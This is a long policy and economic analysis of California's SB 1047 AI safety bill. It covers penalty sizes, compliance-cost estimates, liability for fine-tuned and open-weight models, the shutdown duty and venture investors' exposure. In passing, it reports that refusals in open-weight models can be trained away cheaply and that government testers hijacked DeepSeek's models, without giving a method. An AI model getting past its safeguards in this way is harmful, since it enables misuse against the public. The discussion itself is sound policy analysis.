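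Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so the table below applies the rate of $2 per chip-hour to Epoch AI's compute estimates. The maximum penalties are 10 and 30 percent of that estimated cost.

| Model | Operations | Compute cost | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $694 million | $69 million | $208 million |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $639 million | $64 million | $192 million |
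| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $208 million | $21 million | $63 million |
| A model just over the threshold | 10^26 | $139 million | $14 million | $42 million |

These figures are proportional to the assumed rental rate, so at $3 an hour they would all be 50% higher. The assumed rate appears to be about right, because it gives $50 million for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

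*SB 53 FAQs* states that investors valued xAI at $18 billion in early 2024 and cites reports of as much as $200 billion by 2025. The largest first-violation penalty for Grok-3 would have been 0.4 percent of the lower figure and 0.03 percent of the higher. A company with a high valuation can still be short of cash, but the penalties would also have been small relative to developers' spending and losses. SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 share prospectus that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, so a $21 million penalty would have equalled about half a day of those payments. OpenAI was expected to lose as much as $5 billion in 2024, according to a press report that Andreessen Horowitz cited in its August letter. A $42 million penalty would have added less than 1 percent to that loss.

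The penalty could have hurt a company that had put most of its money into one model. If a startup raised $200 million and spent $139 million of it on a single training run, a first-violation penalty of $14 million would take almost a quarter of the remaining $61 million. A later violation could take two-thirds. Whether SB 1047 threatened startups therefore depends on how many would ever train a model that expensive.

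### Would startups have crossed the line?

In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because, it said, even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" it. The firm wrote that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. It cited a Wall Street Journal article about how much cash AI startups had.

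The amount a company raises is a poor guide to what it spends on training one model. A startup that raises $200 million might spend $120 million of it on compute, with half of that going to experiments and abandoned runs and a quarter to answering customers' questions. The remaining $30 million would buy about 2.2 × 10^25 operations for training the model it releases. The letter also counted data among the costs of training, while the bill counted only compute.

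Epoch AI's estimates support the same conclusion. Inflection AI used about 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, and Mistral used about twice as many for Mistral Large 2. At the assumed rate, those runs cost $14 million and $29 million. Even Anthropic, which had far more money than an early-stage startup, spent less than $100 million training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The firm's claim is more plausible if "training costs" include buying the chips, but SB 1047 used the rental price of the compute that went into the training run. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that a developer would have to invest €234 million, mostly in hardware, to build a model with 10^25 operations. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, argued that investment is the fairer measure because frontier developers often have to buy their own chips. A startup could thus have spent more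 than $100 million and trained a model with only a tenth of the operations that SB 1047 required, but it would have been far from covered under the bill's measure of cost.

The bill might still have covered a few startups. Wiener told a legislative hearing that the startup Imbue would be subject to the bill and supported it, according to a CalMatters transcript. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, though it was worth billions of dollars and could afford an audit.

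### The count of three models

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that at least three models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. A footnote names Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and, on a less certain estimate, GPT-4.

This misreads the definition. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm compared it with the compute that Google, Meta and OpenAI had used for initial training, for which the threshold was 10^26. Probably no covered model existed yet to fine-tune, so the right count was zero. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25, which is below even the lower threshold, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did reach it.

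The firm predicted from this count that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, two or three models passed 10^26 operations in the year after the letter, all from xAI or Anthropic.

The letter also warned that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", because the definition of a covered model derivative set no minimum compute or cost. The version before the legislature that summer did lack a minimum. But creating a derivative did not make anyone a developer, so a startup that connected a covered model to its own software did not take on a developer's duties.

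### What an agency could have changed

A more serious worry is that computing power grows so fast that a threshold that looks enormous one year can look ordinary a few years later. Andreessen Horowitz compared the thresholds with American export controls from the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than today's phones. It added that SB 1047 would soon cover many startups because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost.

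Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations, SB 1047's compute threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 projections ranged from 61 models in a more cautious scenario to 528 in the most aggressive. The institute concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold.

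Moore's law makes the dollar condition harder to meet over time. If the cost of an operation fell by 30 percent a year, the $139 million run would cost $97 million after one year and about $23 million after five, when $100 million would buy more than 4 × 10^26 operations. A startup with a fixed budget would pass the operation count without coming near the dollar floor, which the export controls did not have. More models would have become covered mainly because developers were spending more on each one. Epoch AI's main projection assumes that spending on the largest runs keeps growing, at about threefold a year.

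The firm also objected that a new state body could change the thresholds from 2027 with no "guardrails". The June version of the bill already required that body to aim at the models posing the greatest risk of enabling critical harm, though that instruction was loose. The $100 million cost floor was a much tighter limit. At $2 an hour, a model had to use 7.2 × 10^25 operations to cost that much, so lowering the operation count any further would have covered no more models. The agency could therefore have added only models costing between $100 million and $139 million, or none if rents were below $1.44 an hour. It could have exempted many models by raising the count.

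The agency had much more freedom to change the fine-tuning threshold. When Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter, that threshold had no dollar floor, so the state could have lowered it until a cheap fine-tune made a startup a developer. The August amendments added a $10 million floor, but the agency could still have lowered the threshold to cover fine-tunes that cost between $10 million and $42 million, which a well-funded startup might have paid for. Of the possible threshold changes, a lower fine-tuning threshold was the most likely to affect the firm's smaller companies.

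Removing the agency's power would have brought back the problem of the outdated supercomputer rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to update them, including replacing the measure.

### What every covered developer would have paid for

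The costs a developer was certain to face began before training, when it had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to review the protocol every year and publish an updated version within 30 days of any material change.

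The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Its first statement of compliance was due within 30 days of release. In it, the developer had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and how the protocol might fail to prevent them. The developer also had to give employees a way to report concerns anonymously, with monthly updates on its response.

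Filing an incident report would have cost little. But to meet the 72-hour deadline, a company would have needed staff to watch for events such as stolen weights or a model acting on its own, and to decide whether each one demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

Cloud operators would have had to identify their largest customers, record how each one paid, assess whether each meant to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down a customer's work. These duties would have applied only to clusters with the capacity of about 100,000 H100s or more. A company that sells someone $100 million of computing usually knows the buyer's name and bank already, so the identity check would have cost very little. The shutdown system and record-keeping would probably have cost more, and operators might also have had to assess heavy users who were only running models.

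### Estimates for similar laws

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 1047's duties would have cost a developer. CalChamber (2024) published an economic analysis of the bill, but its figures cover what California stood to lose if companies moved away, including $24 billion in annual wages for 111,259 workers in one "AI-related" industry. That industry code covers research in engineering and the physical and life sciences generally, so many of those workers did not work on AI.

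The closest itemised estimate of compliance costs is The Future Society's, for the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act. That draft required internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society interviewed experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and used audit costs from industries such as medical devices. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend a little over five months on internal tests, costing €644,000. External evaluation added €410,000, and documentation and quality management added €360,000.

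The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the roughly €2 billion that The Future Society thought such a model would require, including the purchase of chips. Measured against a rental cost of $139 million, the share is closer to 1.1 percent. The organisation favoured stricter rules and later supported SB 1047, so it had a reason to find compliance cheap. But it published its assumptions, and several of them raise the estimate, such as counting a second external evaluation in case the model fails the first.

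Rinehart (2025), a critic of such laws, reached a similar figure by a stranger method. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used leading language models to estimate, from the bill's text, how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. At the time, the bill required protocols, tests, audits and incident reports much like those in SB 1047. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, which is less than a year and a half of one person's work even at the high end, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

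*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes an official wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers and a market rate of $395 an hour for some software engineers. At those rates, complying with RAISE would cost between $108,000 and $1.1 million in the first year, or at most 0.8 percent of a $139 million training run. The hours in this calculation are a language model's guess, which is weak evidence about a company's workload. When Rinehart tried the method on a proposed federal rule for reporting large AI models, the estimates ran from 280 to 1,140 hours.

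The federal agency behind that rule had estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents, or 333 hours each if there were fifteen. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third industry group replied that this was much too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company unlikely to train a frontier model, suggested between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company. That would also be less than 1 percent of the cost of the $139 million run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise expected compliance to be a small fraction of development cost, though he based this on the size of the companies rather than a calculation.

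Compliance can far exceed its budget. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) describes the authors' own self-driving startup, PerceptIn, which set aside 20 working days to satisfy regulators in a European city and needed 400. Compliance cost the company $344,000 for an average project, more than twice what it spent on research and development. If SB 1047 had exceeded Rinehart's highest estimate by the same factor of twenty, the first year would have cost about $22 million, which is 16 percent of a $139 million training run and 3.5 percent of the estimated cost of Grok-3. A startup the size of PerceptIn couldn't have paid that, but it couldn't have trained a covered model either.

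The audit was especially hard to price because few firms had done one. *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill's version at the time delayed audits until 2030 because the AI audit industry was still young. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026. But even a $5 million audit would have been a minor expense for xAI or OpenAI.

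Delaying a model's release could have cost developers more than all the paperwork. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, each month of extra testing after training would have postponed about $83 million in revenue. Internal testing, which The Future Society put at five months, might have delayed release by less than that, because it could overlap with training and developers already did some testing before release.

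Security is the hardest cost to estimate. The bill required developers to have protections that matched the risks, including those from sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security and reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third, which would probably stop organised cybercriminals. The Future Society left cybersecurity out of its calculation, and Rinehart's estimate includes too few hours to cover much of it. Fifty security engineers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, more than ten times The Future Society's whole estimate. Companies would have spent some of that money without the bill, since a company that has spent $600 million on a model has its own reasons to protect it from theft.

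## What the bill meant for developers who release model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to protect them from theft, but it cannot monitor, patch or withdraw the copies others download. Four months after Meta released Llama 3, people had downloaded it about 20 million times, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that doing this to a leading open-weight model takes under $2.50 and 45 minutes. The bill's drafters knew about this problem and listed "removing safeguards" among the modifications that a developer's tests had to take into account.

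If a model is capable of helping someone make a bioweapon, a company that hosts it could argue that refusals, monitoring and account bans reduce the risk to a reasonable level. A company that publishes the weights would have to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, so it could safely release only a model that was not dangerous without them.

SB 1047 limited some duties to copies "controlled by" the developer, including the duties to secure derivatives against misuse and report incidents involving them, but it did not limit the most important duties this way. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause or materially enable critical harm, whoever was running them. It could not release a model if a derivative would pose an unreasonable risk. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's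 actions to that derivative. A hosting company could search its logs to do this, but Meta would have needed some identifying mark that survived fine-tuning.

### Who answered for a modified model

The original developer's responsibility depended on what the next person did to the model:

| Change to a covered model | Status under the final text | Who owed the duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| None | Derivative | Original developer |
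| New tools or data, without fine-tuning | Derivative | Original developer |
| Combination with other software | Derivative | Original developer, but only for harm to which the model materially contributed |
| Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | New covered model | The fine-tuner |
| Fine-tuning with fewer operations, costing over $10 million | Derivative | Original developer |
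| Fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less | Not listed | Unclear, but probably the original developer |

The original developer still had some responsibility even after a very large fine-tune, because its testing procedure had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. The bill also banned contract terms that shifted liability, so Meta could not have used Llama's licence to pass its liability to users.

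Wiener made these rules sound more lenient than they were. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports him saying that developers were not responsible if someone tweaked an open model into what was effectively a different one. That was true of a fine-tune above the threshold. But a model whose refusals were removed for $2.50 is also effectively different, and the bill's supporters expected the original developer to be responsible for it.

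### The missing small fine-tunes

The last row of the table comes from an oddity in the final text, which counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that definition covers fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $42 million. Almost every real fine-tune costs far less, so the definition, read literally, left out the cheap removal of safeguards that critics and supporters had argued about for months.

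The $10 million floor in the bill's definition of a derivative was probably a mistake. In June, that definition had no dollar figure. The August amendments added the floor to the definition of a covered model so that people doing small fine-tunes would not become developers. The drafters seem to have added the same wording to the definition of a derivative, where it exempted the original developer instead.

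Law firms described the result in three ways. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the literal wording, while Pillsbury listed fine-tuned copies with no minimum cost. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gave a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations as well as $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. Supporters followed the apparent intention. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, assigns fine-tunes costing less than $10 million to the original developer, and Consumer Watchdog describes the rule the same way.

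Meta's lawyers could have used the gap as an argument, but Meta could not have relied on it. The Attorney General could have sued over the release of the original model, because critical harm included harm that the original had materially enabled. The developer also had to test for the effects of fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning cost. A copy combined with other software also counted as a derivative, and that might describe almost any model in use. A judge would probably have avoided reading the bill to count a $20 million fine-tune as a derivative but not a $2.50 one.

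### How much modification a developer could foresee

If small fine-tunes counted, the original developer remained responsible even after other people had trained the model much further. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) saw this as a serious problem because the developer would have to guarantee that a model would stay safe after fine-tuning with nearly a third of the compute used to train it. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

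The committee compared the amount of text used to train GPT-4 with the amount of fine-tuning text needed to change a model's behaviour. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Thirty percent of 13 trillion is 3.9 trillion, so a developer could have been responsible for fine-tunes almost 20 million times larger than one that already changes behaviour. A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, and the committee acknowledged that the leak might be unreliable, but the gap is too large for either point to matter much.

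The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027. The limit of 3 × 10^25 operations was nearly a third of the original compute only for a model just over 10^26 operations. For a model the size of Grok-3, it is about 6.5 percent. An earlier draft set the limit at 25 percent of the original compute, which would have left the developer of such a model responsible for much larger fine-tunes.

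Even in June, the bill required "reasonable assurance" rather than a guarantee. As Brookings notes, the text explicitly distinguished reasonable assurance from certainty. In August the legislature changed the standard to reasonable care. It also limited the harms covered to those that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch.

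These changes address much of the committee's doubt. If someone spends $9 million teaching a harmless model to design viruses, using data that the developer never had, most of the danger comes from that person's work, and the developer has a good argument that it took reasonable care. Its argument is much weaker if the model could already design viruses and the fine-tune only removed the refusals, because the developer could have discovered that by trying the same fine-tune before release. The bill called for this sort of testing, which is feasible. The remaining difficulty is that if the test shows the model is dangerous, a developer of open weights may have no remedy except to keep them private.

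### The shutdown duty

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so if the duty had extended to every downloaded copy, nobody could lawfully have released the weights of a covered model.

The definition of "full shutdown" changed twice. Before the June hearing, it covered computers in the custody, control or possession of the developer or a cluster operator. It exempted some licensed copies, in language the Chamber of Commerce reasonably found hard to interpret. The June amendments replaced this with three items: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the third item seemed to exempt downloaded copies. But the second item had no such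 limit, and a model is still a covered model after release.

The committee's analysis assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But in an essay for *Fortune* on 6 August, Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later delete. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control.

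Marcus had the better reading, because the committee had stated its purpose and the alternative would have made the limit on derivatives pointless. But Li's concern had some basis in the wording, and a cautious lawyer would have wanted it fixed. The August amendments fixed it by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer". After that, the shutdown duty was no greater a burden for developers of open weights than for anyone else. Mowshowitz considered this a concession to open models, since a dangerous model is a greater threat if nobody can shut it down.

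The bill included a separate shutdown duty for cloud companies, and amendments broadened its wording. The June version would have required them to be able to stop a customer from training a covered model. The final text covered resources used to "train or operate" models under the customer's control, which could include a downloaded copy of Llama. The duty still applied only to customers using enough compute to train a covered model, so it would have affected very few startups.

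### What Meta stood to lose

Among developers that release model weights, Meta was the most likely to train a covered model. Training Llama 3.1-405B took less than half the compute needed to reach the threshold, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued in July 2024 that the next generation could easily exceed it. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to Wiener that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

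An example with invented numbers illustrates the extra liability from releasing weights. If a released model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling a $500 million attack, and a court would find the developer careless half the time, the developer's expected damages are $250,000 a year (0.001 × 0.5 × $500 million). A company that hosts the same model and can stop nine out of ten attacks has expected damages of $25,000 a year. The hosting company may retire the model after two years, for a total of $50,000, while released copies might stay in use for ten years and cost their developer $2.5 million.

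On these assumptions, expected damages are fifty times as high for the released model, but $2.5 million is still less than 2 percent of the cost of a $139 million training run. The developer would also have faced part of that liability under existing negligence law. For expected damages to equal the cost of the run, the annual chance of an attack would have to be above 5 percent, and the bill was meant to keep models that dangerous private. Meta could fairly complain about uncertainty, since nobody knew the probability of an attack or how a jury would judge a release years later.

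Meta might still have stopped releasing its largest models. Understanding AI expected Meta's lawyers to be cautious if one plausible reading of the law exposed the company to a large liability. It also doubted whether Meta could defend a release by pointing to the model's benefits, such as helping companies find flaws in their own software. Negligence law generally weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk, and withholding a useful model is a heavy burden, so Meta would have had a respectable argument, though a jury might not have accepted it after a disaster.

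Meta could also have avoided the risk at little cost by keeping its largest models for its own products. It gave Llama away, whereas OpenAI would lose most of its revenue if it withdrew its main model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, justified giving Llama away by citing the billions of dollars that Meta had saved when other companies adopted and improved its earlier open designs. Such savings are real but slow to arrive. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in its August letter that Meta had recently decided to withhold AI models from the European Union.

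### Developers below the threshold

Unlike Meta, most of those who release weights are academics, small companies and volunteers, and many of them fine-tune someone else's model. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng warned that the bill would shut out open-source teams without revenue because they could not afford lawyers, auditors and lobbyists. Ng also feared that a state body could lower the fine-tuning threshold far enough that small teams would need an audit.

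A team without revenue does not spend $100 million on a training run, so the bill would not have applied to a model it trained from scratch. The August amendments answered Ng's concern about fine-tuning by setting a $10 million floor, which such a team would not reach either. Calvin explains that to count as a developer, a person had to do the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves, so a volunteer could safely add a little more training to a model that others had already modified extensively.

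Li argued that no developer, particularly a "budding" coder, could predict every use of a model. But the bill imposed no duty on budding coders, and it only required the companies it covered to take reasonable care against critical harms. Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold at the time, but predicted that universities would become covered if governments gave them much more money for AI. For that to happen, a university would have to spend over $100 million on compute for a single model.

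Li's better argument was that computer science students would lose something if Meta stopped publishing open-weight models, because they learn by studying models they could never afford to train. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported in June that startups also feared companies like Meta would close their models and leave small firms with nothing. Reason quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren calling an end to open-source releases "the natural response from developers".

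The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. It also objected that, because compute gets cheaper, a company could avoid regulation by training an equivalent model six months later. The second objection weakens the first, because if the cost of training a given model soon falls below $100 million, open developers can publish its equivalent after a delay without any duty under the bill. Understanding AI's more careful forecast was that the market would have closed models at the top and much weaker open ones below. The size of that gap would depend on how quickly costs fell.

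Some opponents still objected after the bill was amended. On 30 August, Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, warned of serious harm to open source. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley said that the changes had reduced the harm but that compliance would remain a significant burden. Wiener responded that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks at the source without unduly burdening everyone who later used their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

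### What startups could lose

Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, explained that free weights save small companies "the expensive parts of model development", so they can spend their money on fine-tuning and their own products. Engine also worried that the bill might regulate startups' own modifications. The bill would not have regulated modifications below the fine-tuning threshold, but startups did have a real stake in the supply of free models.

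Suppose a startup processes 50 billion tokens a month. At illustrative prices, it pays $1 per million tokens to run an open-weight model on rented chips, and a closed model would cost $5. The startup spends $600,000 a year and would spend $3 million, or $2.4 million more, if it had to switch completely.

The expected loss is smaller, because the bill might not have stopped the release and older open models would still be available. If there is a 30 percent chance that the bill prevents the next large release, and half of the startup's work needs that model, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $2.4 million, or $360,000 a year. If only a tenth of the work needs it, the loss is $72,000. For a company of twenty people, $360,000 is a meaningful amount that could pay for one or two engineers. The startup's direct cost under the bill was zero.

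Startups that already buy access to closed models could also lose money. Free weights limit what OpenAI and its competitors can charge, and the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, warned that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. If losing one large open model let closed developers raise their prices by 10 percent, a startup that spends $3 million a year on access would pay another $300,000. At the same 30 percent probability, the expected cost is $90,000 a year.

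### Open-weight releases since 2024

Later releases suggest that startups would have lost less than the critics feared. Many of the strongest open-weight models since 2024 have come from Chinese companies, the best known being DeepSeek, whose models SB 1047 would probably not have covered. A startup that lost access to a new Llama could have built on one of these models instead, so the $72,000 estimate is more realistic than the $360,000 one.

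Even a Chinese model above the threshold would probably have stayed available. The bill did not exempt foreign developers, but California would have struggled to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. The bill might therefore have pushed startups from American open models towards Chinese ones. That would have been a problem for startups whose customers refuse to use Chinese software, and would have done little for safety, given how easily US government testers hijacked DeepSeek's models.

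Free models below the threshold might also have reduced Meta's own liability. SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A free DeepSeek model that was not covered would arguably have been such a source, so if it gave the same cyberattack instructions as Llama, Meta could have argued that the resulting damage was not a critical harm. The exclusion would not have protected Meta if Llama had carried out the attack itself.

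Because Newsom vetoed the bill, these releases do not show how Meta would have behaved under it. In the summer of 2024, a startup that depended on Llama could not have known that so many alternatives would appear, so its fear of losing the next model was reasonable.

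## What venture investors held and how the bill could have reached it

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) owned shares in startups that built on other companies' models and in companies that trained their own. It could have lost money under the bill only if those shares lost value. The size of that risk depends on the firm's holdings, and it has published only a partial list of them.

### What the totals measure

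In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 "AI development firms". Committed capital is the money that outside investors have promised to a firm's funds. Some of it may not yet be invested, and some is in companies unrelated to AI. It also excludes gains and losses, so a fund that has turned $1 billion into $3 billion still has $1 billion of committed capital. *Lies and deception*, a critical article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, calls Andreessen Horowitz a $43 billion firm, perhaps because the larger figure includes gains.

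Most of the money that venture firms invest belongs to outside investors. Mathews (2023) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz is adding major California pension funds to its LP base* that the firm had begun taking money from large California pension funds, which would therefore have shared any loss.

The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group, gave a larger figure. It told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020 (NVCA 2024). A startup that raised the average amount, about $38 million, and spent it all on one training run would still have been far below the bill's $100 million threshold. The typical startup had probably raised much less than the average, because a few companies raise billions. The total therefore shows how much investors had put into California AI startups but gives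 little indication of how much of that money the bill put at risk.

### What the firms owned

Venture firms do not have to publish everything they hold. The public list of investments from a16z leaves out any company that has not given permission for the firm to name it. Five holdings are well enough documented to sort by their exposure to the bill:

| Company | Investor | Models in August 2024 | Exposure to the bill |
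|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Andreessen Horowitz, May 2024 | Trained its own | Direct, from Grok-3 onwards |
| OpenAI | Y Combinator, date unknown; reportedly Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 | Trained its own | Direct, once it passed the threshold |
| Mistral | Andreessen Horowitz, December 2023 and June 2024 | Trained its own, well below the threshold | None yet |
| World Labs | Andreessen Horowitz, by July 2024 | Was developing its own | Direct exposure unlikely |
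| Character.AI | Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 | Had just switched to other companies' models | Indirect, through access to models |

The clearest case is xAI, which named Andreessen Horowitz among the key investors when it announced a $6 billion funding round. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the round valued the company at $24 billion, including the new money, so the round's investors together received a quarter of the company. Andreessen Horowitz's share of that quarter is not public. Nine months after the round, xAI released Grok-3, which passed the compute threshold.

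The evidence that Andreessen Horowitz held shares in OpenAI is weaker. Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, lists it among several firms that together bought just over $300 million of shares. The whole group's purchase would amount to about 1 percent of OpenAI. TechCrunch relied on documents it had seen, and neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz appears to have announced the purchase.

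Y Combinator also owns part of OpenAI, though the size of its stake is hard to establish. An unnamed source told Gruber (2026) that it was about 0.6 percent, which would be worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. At a valuation of $28 billion, the same share would be worth $168 million, so the stake was probably worth far less when the bill was under debate. If the source is right, Y Combinator campaigned against the bill while owning part of a company that the bill would very probably have covered.

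Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models. a16z announced its investment with the slogan "AI should be open" and called Mistral the leading independent team working on open models. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023) dates the investment to December 2023 and puts Mistral's valuation at €2 billion. A second round six months later valued the company at €5.8 billion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2024). Mistral Large 2 cost an estimated $29 million in compute, so the company could have grown considerably before the bill applied to it.

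World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's startup, develops models that can interact with the three-dimensional world. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* names Andreessen Horowitz as one of three firms that led the startup's initial $230 million funding. To train a covered model, World Labs would have had to spend nearly half of that money on compute for a single training run.

Most of the other companies among the nearly 100 probably built on somebody else's model or sold tools to those who did. The firm's cryptocurrency holdings had no visible exposure to the bill. Y Combinator invests in large numbers of very young companies, few of which could have afforded to develop a covered model. Its letter against the bill had more than 140 signatories, some of them in health care and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatures show what kinds of businesses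 objected, but don't prove that Y Combinator held shares in them.

In a September letter asking Newsom for a veto, NVCA (2024) wrote that venture partnerships generally last ten to fifteen years. A fund that bought shares in 2023 might still own them in 2035, when the bill could have covered many more models.

### Penalties and compliance costs

Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of a developer and a court orders the developer to pay a $150 million penalty. If the company's value falls by the amount of the penalty, the fund loses $7.5 million. That is about 0.02 percent of $35 billion, but it would be 0.75 percent of a $1 billion fund that held the shares.

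Even this example favors the investors' argument by assuming a large penalty. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the compute cost, so a $150 million penalty would require a $1.5 billion training run. For Grok 4, the largest known run, the maximum for a first violation would have been about $69 million, and a 5 percent shareholder's share would have been about $3.5 million.

Compliance costs would have been even smaller. If a developer had overspent its budget as badly as the self-driving startup PerceptIn did, its first year of compliance might have cost $22 million, and the same shareholder would have borne $1.1 million of that.

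Damages after a catastrophe could have been much worse for investors. A large enough award could have wiped out a 5 percent stake in xAI, which was worth $1.2 billion at the company's May 2024 valuation. An ordinary minority investor would have lost no more than its stake, since the bill's clause on corporate structure posed almost no risk to such investors. Developers already faced most of this liability under existing law, so the bill would only have made a claim more likely to succeed.

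### Access to models

The bill could have affected many more of a fund's companies by reducing the supply of open-weight models. Under the earlier assumptions about prices and probabilities, a startup that relied on free models might have expected to lose between $72,000 and $360,000 a year if the bill discouraged Meta from releasing its next model.

Suppose a fund owns 15 percent of each of 100 such startups and that buyers value a company at ten times its yearly profit. At the lower figure, each startup loses $720,000 in value, and the fund loses 100 × 0.15 × $720,000, or about $11 million. At the higher figure, the fund loses $54 million. Both estimates are probably too high for Andreessen Horowitz, because not all of its 100 companies depended on free models.

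Some of Andreessen Horowitz's companies might have gained from the bill. Mistral, whose models were far below the threshold, competed with Meta's Llama. If Meta had kept its best models private, some of the startups that used Llama would have turned to Mistral. Andreessen Horowitz would have lost money on the startups and made some of it back on Mistral.

### Valuations and exit prices

What matters most to a fund is the price that a later buyer will pay for its shares. Suppose that investors expect a startup to sell for $1 billion in seven years and want a return of 20 percent a year. They will value it today at

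$1 billion ÷ 1.20^7 = $279 million.

If an uncertain new law makes investors require a 21 percent annual return, the value falls to $263 million, a drop of almost 6 percent. At 22 percent, the drop is about 11 percent. These drops happen only because investors have become a little more nervous. Nobody in this example has paid a penalty, and the startup may never train a covered model.

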